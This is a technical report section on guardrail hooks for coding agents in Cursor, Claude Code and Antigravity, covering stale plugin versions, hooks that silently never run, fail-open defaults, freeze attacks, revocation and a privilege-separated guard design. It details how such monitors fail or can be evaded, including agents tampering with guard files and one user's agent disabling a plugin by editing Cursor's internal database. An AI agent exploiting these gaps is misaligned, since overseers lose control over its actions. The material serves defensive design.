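Unless the user reloads the plugins, an agent that works through the night could keep using the old guard until morning, even though the repaired version is on the same disk. According to Anthropic, even a reload may not activate a newly installed plugin if doing so would mean resending the conversation to the model at full price, but the user can force the activation.

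### Cursor plugins stuck on old commits

A user who reported *Plugin marketplace sync is stale* in July 2026 had compared three of these copies for a plugin called zion-nocode:

| Copy | Version | Date of the commit |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 2.1.5 | 13 July |
| Cursor's local marketplace copy | 2.1.3 | 12 July |
| Installed cache | 2.0.21 | 5 July |

The installed plugin was six releases behind, and the button for updating or reinstalling it did not update it. A Cursor employee confirmed the bug. When a user adds a personal plugin by its GitHub address, Cursor pins it to the commit current at that moment, and the button reinstalls that commit.

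*/add-plugin GitHub imports can get stuck on stale plugin versions*, a report from June, describes more attempts to get rid of an old commit. The user removed the marketplace, but it came back after a restart. The user also deleted the cached files, but Cursor recreated them with the same old version. Meanwhile, the marketplace page showed a recent "last updated" date. An employee reproduced the problem and recommended the user's own workaround of copying the repository to the computer and loading the plugin from there. This works, but the user has to fetch every update by hand.

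Cursor made it hard to notice any of this because it didn't show which version of a plugin was installed. In *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*, a Cursor employee told Msusu that Cursor ties each installed marketplace plugin to a commit hash and replaces the whole plugin when it updates. But users couldn't choose the hash or compare it with the newest one.

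In March, a user reported in *Team Marketplace* that changes to plugins distributed through a company's private team marketplace didn't arrive, even with automatic refresh turned on. Staff announced a fix, but in another test in April, changes still hadn't arrived after a couple of hours, and staff mentioned several more open bugs.

### Old versions in Claude Code

The release notes of context-mode, a plugin for Claude Code, list four user reports about Claude Code's cache. In one, an automatic update deleted the old version's folder while a session was still using it, which broke all the plugin's hooks. In another, a user complained that Claude Code never deleted old versions. The other two were about Claude Code loading the wrong version, in one case after the user had reinstalled the plugin.

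In a developer's account from MadAppGang, a session started with six tools from a server that the plugin had dropped two major versions earlier, while newer commands were missing. If the dropped server had contained a security flaw, the flaw would have come back with it.

Claude Code now keeps each plugin version in its own folder and waits about 14 days after an update before removing the old one, so that sessions already using it can finish. This should prevent the first problem and largely deal with the second. The change doesn't explain why Claude Code sometimes loaded the wrong version, so reinstalling a plugin still doesn't prove that the new guard is running.

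Context-mode's developers didn't wait for Anthropic and made their plugin repair a missing folder itself. It does this partly through an extra hook stored outside the plugin's folder, so that the hook survives if the cache breaks. This is practical, but the hook might also remain after somebody removes the plugin. Malware uses the same method to stay on a machine, so it would be better for guard plugins not to use it.

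### Installed but silent

A guard can also fail to run even when it is up to date. One company had put guardrail hooks in a private Cursor plugin and installed it for all its employees. In *Cursor CLI ignores hooks from marketplace plugin*, from June 2026, it reported that the hooks ran in Cursor's editor but not in its command-line version. An employee confirmed this. The command-line version did load the plugin's rules and skills, so anyone checking the plugin could easily have concluded that it was working.

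Google's Antigravity appears to have had the opposite problem. In August, Ryujin reported in *Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks (PreToolUse/PostToolUse)* that a hook meant to block the installation of one package never ran in the editor. Another user then registered a test hook in every documented way. It ran on each tool call in the command-line version, but never in the editor or the desktop app. The test is convincing because the command-line runs show that the hook itself worked. However, Google hadn't confirmed a bug, and a July blog post seems to show hooks running in the editor.

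According to *Cloud env is not loading team plugins (at all)*, the first Cursor cloud session after a change to a team's plugins started with no plugins, not even the old ones, but the second session had them. A company that had just repaired its guard plugin would therefore have run its next cloud task without a guard.

*Hooks returning deny do not seem to block tool execution*, from March, describes a guard that ran and correctly returned a denial, but Cursor didn't apply it to file reads.

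Anthropic's security-guidance plugin skips some of its work by design. Anthropic documents these conditions, in addition to the limits on files and reviews per hour:

- Outside a Git repository, the plugin skips its end-of-turn and commit reviews without a message. Only the quick pattern check remains.
- Without a login to Anthropic or another configured provider, it skips every review that needs a model.
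- With a Python version older than 3.10, or after a failed installation of the Agent SDK, the commit review becomes a simpler one that doesn't explore the surrounding code. Users who reach Claude through Amazon or Google lose the model reviews completely.
- If the user wrote extra patterns in a YAML file and the library for reading such files is missing, the plugin ignores the file.
- After three end-of-turn reviews in a row, it stops and returns control to the user.

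Most of these are reasonable, since the plugin can't compare versions of a project that has no version history. Not telling the user is harder to defend. The plugin shows a one-time notice if Python is too old, and it keeps a log, but few people read the log of a tool that seems to be working.

The best test is to ask the agent to do something harmless that the guard should block. Running the guard's script by hand isn't enough. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a Windows user's script correctly denied access when the user ran it. But Cursor put an invisible character in front of the input when it ran the script, so the script couldn't read the request and its error handling allowed the action. After a small correction, the user saw the guard block the agent. The museum would need to repeat such a test in the editor, on the command line and in the cloud, and again after updates.

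### Letting the action through or stopping it

Cursor's hooks normally fail open, as Claude Code's do, but a developer can set a hook to fail closed, according to Cursor's *Hooks*. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user's script returned a denial in the wrong format, and Cursor ran the command. A Cursor employee agreed that failing open "is the wrong default" for security hooks.

Some guard makers disagree. cdot65's *Design Decisions* describes a guard that sends prompts to an online scanning service and lets them through if the service is down, for much the same reason that Gen Digital gives for Sage. Cisco's guard, DefenseClaw, also fails open by default. But according to Cisco's *Fail modes*, a customer can block actions after a faulty reply from the service and still allow them when the service can't be reached.

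A bug reported in August shows a drawback of failing closed. *Cursor CLI 2026.08.04 leaks CLAUDE_PLUGIN_ROOT between concurrent plugin hooks* describes a user with two plugins whose hooks ran at the same time. Cursor mixed up their folders, so one guard looked for its files in the other plugin's folder, failed, and blocked every shell command. Each plugin worked on its own. The quickest fix was to turn one off, and a person in a hurry may turn off the guard.

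Harness updates can also change what counts as a failure. *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed* reports that a May version of Cursor blocked actions when a hook returned an empty value, which earlier versions had treated as approval. The new behaviour is safer, but it stopped work for people whose hooks had functioned before the update.

The right choice depends on the action. If PhotoGuard crashes while the agent is reading the opening hours, the museum loses little by letting the agent continue. If PhotoGuard crashes just before a deletion, letting the agent continue might destroy the photos, whereas wrongly blocking the command would only delay the work by a few minutes. The museum should therefore fail closed for deletions, publishing and anything else it can't undo. When nobody is there to answer a question, the agent can leave that step and carry on with others.

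Failing closed covers only the failures that the harness can detect. The Windows user had chosen to fail closed, but it didn't help because the broken script returned a valid approval. Guards have to report their own errors to the harness instead of returning an approval.

### Which bugs have been fixed

The table gives the latest public information on the main bugs. Staff don't always update a forum thread after fixing a bug, so some of the open bugs may be fixed by now.

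| Bug | Status |
|---|---|
| Cursor keeps plugins added from GitHub on an old commit | Confirmed, with no date for a fix |
| Cursor's team marketplaces don't refresh automatically | Staff announced a fix, but users still had trouble in April |
| Cursor's first cloud session after an update has no plugins | Staff found the cause and were working on a fix |
| Cursor's command-line version skips plugin hooks | Apparently fixed in August |
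| Cursor mixes up the folders of two plugins | Staff were tracking it in August |
| Guards on Windows can't read Cursor's input | Workaround only, with no date for a fix |

The evidence for the one apparent fix is in *Cursor-agent CLI never invokes hooks.json on Linux (2026.08.11)* (Pingul, 2026), which quotes the claim in release notes that plugin hooks "now execute and refresh". The bug with the mixed-up folders supports this, since it could only happen if the hooks were running. Pingul's own hooks seemed not to run on Linux, but staff found that Cursor had started them and they had then failed. Cursor hadn't shown the errors anywhere a user would look.

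Similar complaints continued. Several threads active on the Cursor Forum in early November had titles about hooks that never ran on Windows or a guard that Cursor couldn't start, which left the shell blocked. These titles are only users' claims.

### Noticing that a copy is old

A valid signature doesn't show that a catalogue is current. If the museum's marketplace signed its catalogue in March, the signature is still valid in June, although the marketplace has since published PhotoGuard 2.2. Someone who controls the museum's connection could hide the repair by continuing to send the March catalogue, which is called a freeze attack. The museum would also miss the repair if its catalogue stopped refreshing because of a fault.

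The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is an open specification for update systems that addresses this with signed statements that expire. It uses four kinds of statement, or metadata:

- The root metadata lists the keys that may sign everything else.
- The targets metadata lists the files on offer, with their hashes.
- The snapshot metadata gives the current version number of the targets metadata, so nobody can combine new and old lists.
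- The timestamp metadata identifies the current snapshot. It expires soon, perhaps after a day, and the marketplace signs a new one even when nothing else has changed.

Suppose the marketplace's timestamp on Monday is number 40, which expires at noon on Tuesday. When PhotoGuard 2.2 comes out on Monday afternoon, the marketplace signs timestamp 41. If the museum's harness still receives timestamp 40 on Wednesday, it detects that the timestamp has expired and reports that it can't confirm which version is current. An attacker can't extend the expiry date without the marketplace's signing key. If the harness has already received timestamp 41, it also rejects timestamp 40, which stops an attacker from offering an older catalogue with a known flaw.

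The museum's computer needs a roughly correct clock for this, and the marketplace has to keep the timestamp key on a server that signs every day. A thief who stole only that key could hide new releases for longer but couldn't sign a malicious PhotoGuard, because the targets metadata needs a different key.

TUF would have helped only partly with the Cursor bugs. It lets a harness detect that its list of plugins is old, but in the July report, Cursor already had version 2.1.3 in its local marketplace copy and still ran 2.0.21. To catch that, a harness has to compare the current metadata with the plugin it has loaded and show the user any difference.

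### Withdrawing a bad version

Many systems handle updates much better than revocations, which mark a particular version as one that must no longer run, whether or not a replacement exists. When PyPI quarantined guardrails-ai, new downloads stopped, but machines that already had the malicious version kept it. Similarly, a marketplace that uses TUF can remove a file from the targets metadata so that nobody downloads it again, but the specification doesn't require anyone to uninstall it.

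A harness that supported revocation would fetch a signed list of withdrawn hashes and check it each time it loaded a plugin. It would also have to check during long sessions, or the overnight agent would keep using the withdrawn version until morning. Disabling a plugin would also have to stop it completely. Antigravity's command-line version needed a fix because disabled plugins still ran their hooks, according to the changelog quoted in Ryujin's thread. *Disabled plugin slash commands still appear in Cursor CLI / menu* reports that a resumed Cursor session still offered a disabled plugin's commands, but this isn't a fair test because the user's agent had disabled the plugin by editing Cursor's internal database.

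Removing a revoked guard also removes its protection. If the marketplace withdraws PhotoGuard 2.2 and the harness simply removes it, the agent can delete photos unchecked. The harness could block deletions until the museum has a replacement. If version 2.1 was safe, the developer could also republish its files as 2.3, so users would get the old code without their harnesses having to accept a lower version number.

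Whoever controls the list of withdrawn versions can switch off a guard on every machine at once. A marketplace should therefore sign the list with a separate key, and withdrawing a guard should block the risky actions it checked.

### A three-day cooldown

Waiting until a new version has been public for three days before installing it would have kept guardrails-ai 0.10.1, which PyPI quarantined within hours, out of the museum's harness. It would not keep out a malicious version that stays undiscovered for a week.

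The waiting period has to start when the marketplace first receives the exact snapshot. Authors can set a commit's date themselves, and new code placed under an old tag, as happened with Trivy, would otherwise skip the wait.

A cooldown also works less well if everyone uses one, because people discover some attacks only when a user's machine malfunctions, as happened with LiteLLM. Waiting would still have some value, because researchers who scan new packages can find attacks before users install them.

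Waiting to update is a risk when the new version fixes a flaw. PhotoGuard 2.2 comes out on Monday at noon, and its release notes explain which deletions 2.1 missed. The museum installs it on Thursday at noon. If someone starts exploiting the flaw on Tuesday, a day after the fix, as happened with the Witty worm, the museum is exposed for two days that it could have avoided. Any fault in the cache adds to the delay. The zion-nocode user was eight days behind even without a cooldown.

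An exception for urgent fixes would let the museum install 2.2 on Monday afternoon. The exception is worth using when hostile input could plausibly reach the museum's copy and the flaw is either public or already used by attackers. A fix for a rare crash can wait until Thursday.

The exception gives attackers a way around the cooldown. If PhotoGuard's developer can mark a release as urgent, anyone who steals the developer's account can do the same and send a malicious version to every user immediately. Someone else, such as the marketplace's reviewers or the museum's administrator, should have to approve an urgent release. They should approve one exact hash, so that the exception doesn't also admit a version published an hour later.

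Revocations should skip the three-day cooldown, because a harness that waited would keep running a version already known to be malicious.

Until Thursday, the museum can also leave PhotoGuard 2.1 in place and remove the agent's permission to delete photos until the repaired version arrives. The museum then avoids trusting a new release in a hurry, but goes a few days without automatic tidying.

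## Microsoft Defender and agent monitors: giving a guard fewer privileges

The museum would worry much less about a hurried update to PhotoGuard if the plugin could only give a verdict on a tool call. Pins, signatures and cooldowns are meant to keep bad code out of a guard, while reducing the guard's privileges limits what bad code can do once it gets in. Fewer privileges also help when a hostile file exploits a bug in genuine code. The idea dates back to the 1970s, and Microsoft has been applying it to antivirus software since 2018, slowly and with gaps.

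### Always invoked, tamper-proof and small

In 1972, James Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The study describes a reference monitor, a component that checks whether a program has permission each time it tries to use data or a device. The system must invoke the monitor on every access, and the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it. The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly, so that they can rely on it.

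Most agent guards fall short on all of these points. Claude Code doesn't run a hook when it inserts a file the user mentions with an @ sign, and Cursor's command-line version skipped plugin hooks for a while. A hook also checks only the text of a command, so an approved script can open a hundred files without another check. The guard's files usually belong to the user account the agent runs under. A guard that interprets shell commands, web pages and several programming languages is too big for anyone to verify completely.

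Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from a mistake, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators only have to examine the few programs that had it.

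The principle is hard to apply to a program that needs strong privileges for one small task, since the whole program normally gets them. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman, 2003) addresses this problem in OpenSSH, which lets people log in to remote computers. OpenSSH needed the powerful root account to start a user's session, but also had to read messages from people before it knew who they were.

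Provos and his colleagues split the server into two processes. One has almost no rights and reads the messages. The other keeps root access, but it only carries out a short list of requests, such as checking a password, and refuses any that come at the wrong stage of the login. An attacker who exploits a bug in the message-reading code therefore controls a process that can do very little. They called this privilege separation. (Saltzer and Schroeder's "separation of privilege" means something else, a lock that needs two keys.)

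### Defender's scanner in a sandbox

Microsoft's antivirus engine had much the same problem as OpenSSH. Stevens (2018), in *Windows Defender's Sandbox*, pointed out that it parsed untrusted files with high privileges, and researchers had already found flaws in its parsers. Microsoft hadn't seen attackers exploit those flaws, but in October 2018 it introduced a version that could scan files inside a sandbox.

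Microsoft's engineers sorted the engine's work into tasks that needed full privileges and tasks that didn't. They moved the riskiest ones, such as scanning untrusted input and unpacking archives, into a new process with very few privileges. As with a web browser's sandbox, an attacker who exploits a parser in that process needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the machine.

The main difficulty was speed, because Defender often checks a file while another program waits for it, and small delays add up. Copying every file into the sandbox would have been slow, especially on older disks. Letting the sandbox use the privileged process's open files directly would have been faster, but in many cases it would also have given the sandbox significant privileges. Microsoft instead let the sandbox request only the parts of a file it needs.

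Both processes also need the malware signatures, so they share one copy that neither can change while running. The engineers had to keep the two processes from waiting for each other forever, and keep the sandbox from starting new scans by itself.

The privileged process continued to repair infected programs, which involves rewriting a program file to restore its contents from before the infection. If the sandbox could do this, an attacker who had taken it over could use the repair function to alter programs.

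Eight years later, administrators still can't assume the sandbox is on. Microsoft's documentation explains how to turn it on with a machine-wide setting and a restart, but doesn't state the default. If the sandbox is off, scanning happens inside the privileged process. Administrators can tell whether it is on by checking that the separate scanning process is running.

A sandbox also doesn't protect the code outside it. It would probably not have prevented the 2026 Defender flaw involving file links, because in Microsoft's design the privileged process supplies the file's contents. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026) reports that someone who is already an administrator can misuse Defender's privileged clean-up driver, though nobody has seen this in a real attack.

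### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

The sandbox reduces what an attacker gains from a flaw in the scanner. It wouldn't have prevented the July 2024 outage, when CrowdStrike's sensor failed inside the Windows kernel. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the same kind of failure normally crashes only the program itself.

Security companies had reasons to run code in the kernel. *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* lists five Sophos kernel drivers. Windows requires one of them before a product can register as antivirus software. Two monitor files and processes, and two handle network traffic. From the kernel, Sophos can stop an action before it happens and protect its product even when malware has compromised part of Windows.

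Microsoft discussed alternatives with security companies at a summit in September 2024. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that a new interface would enter private preview that July. Microsoft also required the companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and watch for problems.

The new interface, called the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Windows now does the work inside the kernel and reports events to a security product, which runs in user mode and can block them. The first release covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of system resources. Microsoft's list doesn't include network traffic, for which Sophos uses two of its five drivers. Windows can also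 restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup.

Few customers have this protection yet. Microsoft expects Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint to support the platform by the end of 2026. A preview of Defender, CrowdStrike's Falcon and ESET's business product should follow in the first quarter of 2027, and products from SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI by mid-2027.

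Even then, the transition will be only partial, according to Cimpanu's *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026). Bitdefender calls the platform an alternative to the kernel, but CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection Falcon customers already count on", so CrowdStrike seems unlikely to give up its driver soon.

Vendors have mostly supported the project in public. ESET's chief technology officer, Juraj Malcho, told Dark Reading that the company's support depended on the changes not weakening security, slowing products down or limiting the differences between them.

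Some outside experts were more doubtful. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in the design of Windows, said in a March 2026 Channel Dive article that a kernel driver can stop a new process before it does anything, whereas a program in user mode finds out afterwards and may react too slowly. The finished platform addresses at least part of this concern, because Microsoft says products can use it to block events. How quickly and reliably they do so will be clearer when more of them have shipped.

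Jeff Tang, an independent consultant, objected that a security product running in user mode has the same privileges as the malware it is trying to stop, so each can try to shut down the other. ESET's Tony Anscombe also worried that customers might turn features off if their computers became slower.

Sophos has already made similar changes on other systems. On Linux, it replaced its own kernel driver with a standard interface, and its current products scan files in the background and respond afterwards. On Macs, Apple offered vendors a new interface for a year and then removed their access to the kernel. Microsoft has so far kept kernel access available, so customers aren't forced to change, but vendors have less reason to finish moving out of the kernel.

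A guard that runs outside the kernel can still have high privileges. Defender's main engine process runs in user mode, but under the SYSTEM account. If it crashes, it is less likely to stop the computer, but an attacker who takes it over still gains nearly full control. Agent hooks already run outside the kernel, so Defender's sandbox is a more useful model for PhotoGuard than moving code out of the kernel.

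### PhotoGuard in two parts

A split PhotoGuard would have a reader and an enforcer. The reader parses commands, web pages and scripts that a stranger may have written. It has no passwords, network connection or permission to write files. The enforcer is a small program that receives each tool call from the harness, applies a few fixed rules and sends the call to the reader for a second assessment.

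The reader can answer only "allow", "ask" or "block", with the number of a standard message if the user needs an explanation. It can't write its own messages, because text from a guard can steer the agent, as in Pluto's experiment with Hookify.

The enforcer applies whichever result is stricter, its own or the reader's. Suppose the museum has a fixed rule that a person must approve every deletion from the photos folder. The reader's output can change that "ask" to a "block" but never to an "allow".

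The harness needs to impose these limits. A plugin developer could already write a hook that starts with the user's full permissions and then launches a sandboxed process to do the parsing. That would protect the museum fairly well against a hostile web page, but not at all against a hijacked update, because the attacker could leave out the sandbox.

For guards that look up web addresses, such as Sage, the harness could provide a separate lookup service that contacts one fixed server and returns a rating. The service should accept only addresses that appear in the tool call. Otherwise, a compromised reader could leak private data by putting it in a made-up address.

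If the reader is a language model, the harness could send it the text without giving it any tools. A page might still cause the model to answer "allow", and no sandbox prevents that, but the attacker couldn't use the model to do anything else.

### A change to the opening hours

Suppose the museum decides to stay open until 18:00 on Sundays instead of 17:00, and asks its agent to update the website. With the split guard, the edit would go like this:

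1. The model produces a tool call to edit the opening-hours page. The harness holds the call and sends its text to the enforcer.
2. The enforcer works out which file the edit would change. The file is in the website folder and isn't a photo, so no fixed rule objects.
3. The enforcer numbers the request and sends a copy to the reader, together with the current text of the page.
4. The reader looks for anything suspicious, such as a hidden script or a link to an unfamiliar site. It finds only a new closing time, and answers "allow" with the request's number.
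5. The enforcer checks that this is a permitted answer, that the number matches and that the answer arrived in time.
6. The enforcer tells the harness that it has no objection. The harness then does its normal permission check and makes the edit.

The edit in step 6 has to be exactly the one the reader examined. If another hook changes the call, the harness would need to submit the changed version for another verdict.

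If the reader crashes, the enforcer receives no valid answer and asks the user.

The table compares the damage each part can do with the damage an ordinary hook can do. It assumes that the harness confines both parts, lets the enforcer read only the website folder, and accepts only a verdict from the enforcer.

| Compromised part | What an attacker could do | What would stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
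| Ordinary hook | Read, change or send out the user's files, use the user's keys, approve or rewrite tool calls | Other users' private files and protected system files |
| Reader | Approve calls that only the reader would have stopped, or block harmless ones | Keys, the network, writing to files, and the enforcer's fixed rules |
| Enforcer | Read the website folder and ignore both the fixed rules and the reader | Keys, the network, writing to files, and the harness's own permission check |

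A compromised reader could still let through a malicious script that the museum relied on it to catch, and the script could then do damage with the agent's permissions. The split prevents theft by the reader itself, but a compromised reader could still be worse than no guard because the museum may trust a verdict it shouldn't.

The split would also make updates easier to manage. New parsers and detection rules would go into the reader, where a malicious release couldn't copy the museum's passwords as the guardrails-ai release could have. The enforcer would rarely change, so the museum could pin it to a hash and have someone read every new version, which is realistic for a few hundred lines of code.

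### What Claude Code limits today

Claude Code's documentation contains some of the pieces for this design, but hooks that run commands still get the user's full permissions.

A plugin can include helper agents, to which Claude hands particular tasks. For security reasons, Anthropic doesn't let these agents bring their own hooks or tool servers, or set their own permission mode. A plugin's developer can also restrict a helper's tools, so a reviewing agent might be unable to edit files. These limits are sensible, but they apply only to the helper. The same plugin can include hooks and tool servers separately, and those hooks can edit files even if the helper can't.

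Plugins can also start background commands, which Anthropic calls monitors, that run for the whole session and send Claude notifications. Monitors only watch and report, but they run unsandboxed at the same trust level as hooks. If the user disables the plugin partway through a session, monitors already running continue until the session ends.

Claude Code places tighter restrictions on plugins it finds in a project's own skills folder. Such a plugin loads only after the user accepts the folder, its tool servers need separate approval, and its background commands don't load at all. So Claude Code can already treat a plugin's components differently depending on where the plugin came from, but the documented extra restrictions don't cover hooks.

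Prompt hooks and agent hooks are closer to the split guard than ordinary command hooks are. A prompt hook is fairly similar to the split guard's reader, since a language model gives the verdict and no script from the plugin has to run. An agent hook also gives the reviewing model tools for more complicated checks. These tools can make the model more thorough, but they also give an attacker more to gain by misleading it.

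Claude Code and Codex can also run the model's shell commands in a sandbox that restricts file and network access. In Claude Code, hooks run outside it, so a user who turns on the sandbox may put tighter limits on the agent than on a guardrail plugin from a developer they don't know.

A sandbox can stop every program the agent starts, including the script that opens a hundred files, from reaching the photos folder. But it can't easily distinguish a sensible edit to the opening hours from a malicious one, because both write to the same file. A hook can examine an edit's content but may miss what a program does later.

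Apostolopoulos (2026), in *When the Guardrails Slip*, argues for hooks because companies can apply one policy across Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot. His company, Endor Labs, is building a product on this idea, so his account of the limits of hooks is fairly credible. He writes that a hook layer is "not a sandbox and shouldn't be sold as one". Hooks can't stop an attack that happens before the harness loads them, and an attacker already running code inside the harness can probably get around them.

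### A separate process with the same permissions

Some developers, including Qoris, advertise that their guards run outside the agent's process. Claude Code starts Qoris' guard, *Knox*, as a separate program on each tool call, and Qoris says that hidden instructions in a prompt can't disable Knox.

The separate process does have benefits. Text in the model's context can't rewrite Knox's code, and a crash in Knox needn't crash Claude Code.

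But two programs can run separately and still have access to the same files. Qoris describes no separate account or sandbox for Knox, so as an ordinary hook it would run with the user's permissions. Knox reads scripts before the agent runs them, logs every tool call, and can send alerts to a web address. It therefore parses files that an attacker may have written while having access to the disk and the network. If one of those files exploited a flaw in Knox, the process boundary would protect Claude Code's memory but not the user's private keys.

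PhotoGuard's reader would need to run in a separate process so that it didn't share memory with the program that had the keys. It would also need reduced privileges so that it couldn't read the keys from the disk.

The parts also need a safe way to communicate. Developers often link programs on one computer through a local network connection and assume outsiders can't reach it. Microsoft explains why this assumption fails when an agent on the same computer browses the web in its report on AutoJack, a flaw in a prototype tool for building agents. Microsoft concludes that local services which control other software need authentication, authorisation and isolation. The affected code never appeared in a PyPI release, but the lesson applies to any enforcer that accepts requests from other programs.

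### Would the split guard miss more attacks?

A guard that sees less will probably catch less, especially if it can't see the earlier actions that Křoustek considers so important.

The reader can still examine a lot of data with few privileges. The enforcer could send it the session's earlier tool calls and any project files it needs, much as Defender's privileged process supplies pieces of a file to the scanner. The reader might then receive private text, but it would have no network connection to send that text out. Starting a new reader for each session would also keep an attacker from collecting secrets across sessions.

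Some checks would get harder. If a script in the project calls another script from the user's home folder, the enforcer might withhold the second script from the reader. The reader would then have to return "ask", and a user who got twenty of these questions a day would stop reading them. The museum could reduce the number by listing a few extra folders that the enforcer may read, preferably excluding the folder that holds the private keys.

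A guard that also repairs damage is even harder to restrict. To restore a deleted photo, PhotoGuard would need write access to the photos folder. Defender's engineers kept repair out of the sandbox, and PhotoGuard's developer should likewise keep it out of the reader. A separate backup program would be simpler, since it could save copies without understanding web pages or shell commands.

### More connections and more waiting

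Every connection between two parts can have its own bugs. The reader's three possible answers are easy to check. Its requests for files are riskier, because the enforcer must check that a harmless-looking name in the website folder isn't a link to something elsewhere. Defender's engine got this check wrong in 2026, even though far more engineers work on it than on most plugins.

The enforcer should therefore offer as few services as possible. If it sends the reader one file with each request and refuses all others, the developer has much less to get wrong, though the reader will miss some attacks that involve several files.

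Splitting a guard is also a lot of work for a small developer, particularly because Windows, macOS and Linux have different sandboxes. A harness company could build the confinement once and use it for all plugins. Then the developer would only have to write the checks, and the user wouldn't have to trust each plugin to confine itself.

Delay matters less for an agent guard than for antivirus software, which may have to check thousands of file operations. Qoris reports that Knox adds about 80 milliseconds to each tool call. An agent that made 500 calls in an afternoon would take 40 seconds longer, and starting a second process each time might roughly double the delay. Most users wouldn't notice even that. If the reader is a large language model, each check could take several seconds, so PhotoGuard might use a model only for deletions and for changes that publish the site.

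### Programs that run as the same user

Tang's objection to security products in user mode applies even more strongly to agent guards. If the agent and PhotoGuard run under the same account, any program the agent starts may be able to edit PhotoGuard's files, change the settings that load it or stop its process. Sandboxing the reader doesn't prevent this, because the sandbox restricts only the reader.

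A guard can watch for attempts to change its own settings, as Knox does. This helps, but it covers only the changes the guard notices, so it falls well short of Anderson's requirement that the programs under control be unable to tamper with the monitor.

Running PhotoGuard as an administrator would keep the agent from tampering with it. It would also bring back the danger Defender's engineers were trying to reduce, a highly privileged parser, unless the reader stayed confined and only the enforcer had the higher privileges. Even a small enforcer might have a flaw, and an attacker who exploited it would control the whole computer instead of one user's files.

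Lowering the agent's privileges would be safer than raising the guard's. In its AutoJack report, Microsoft recommends running a web-browsing agent under a different account from the developer's, or in a container or virtual machine. The museum could give its agent an account with access to the website folder and little else, and keep PhotoGuard and its settings under another account, where the agent can't change them. The harness would also have to run outside the agent's account, and pass to that account only the calls that PhotoGuard and the permission check had allowed.

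This takes more effort than installing a plugin. Someone has to create the accounts, move the website files and fix the permissions when the agent can't open something it needs. But the restricted account would keep the agent away from the museum's other files even if PhotoGuard didn't run.
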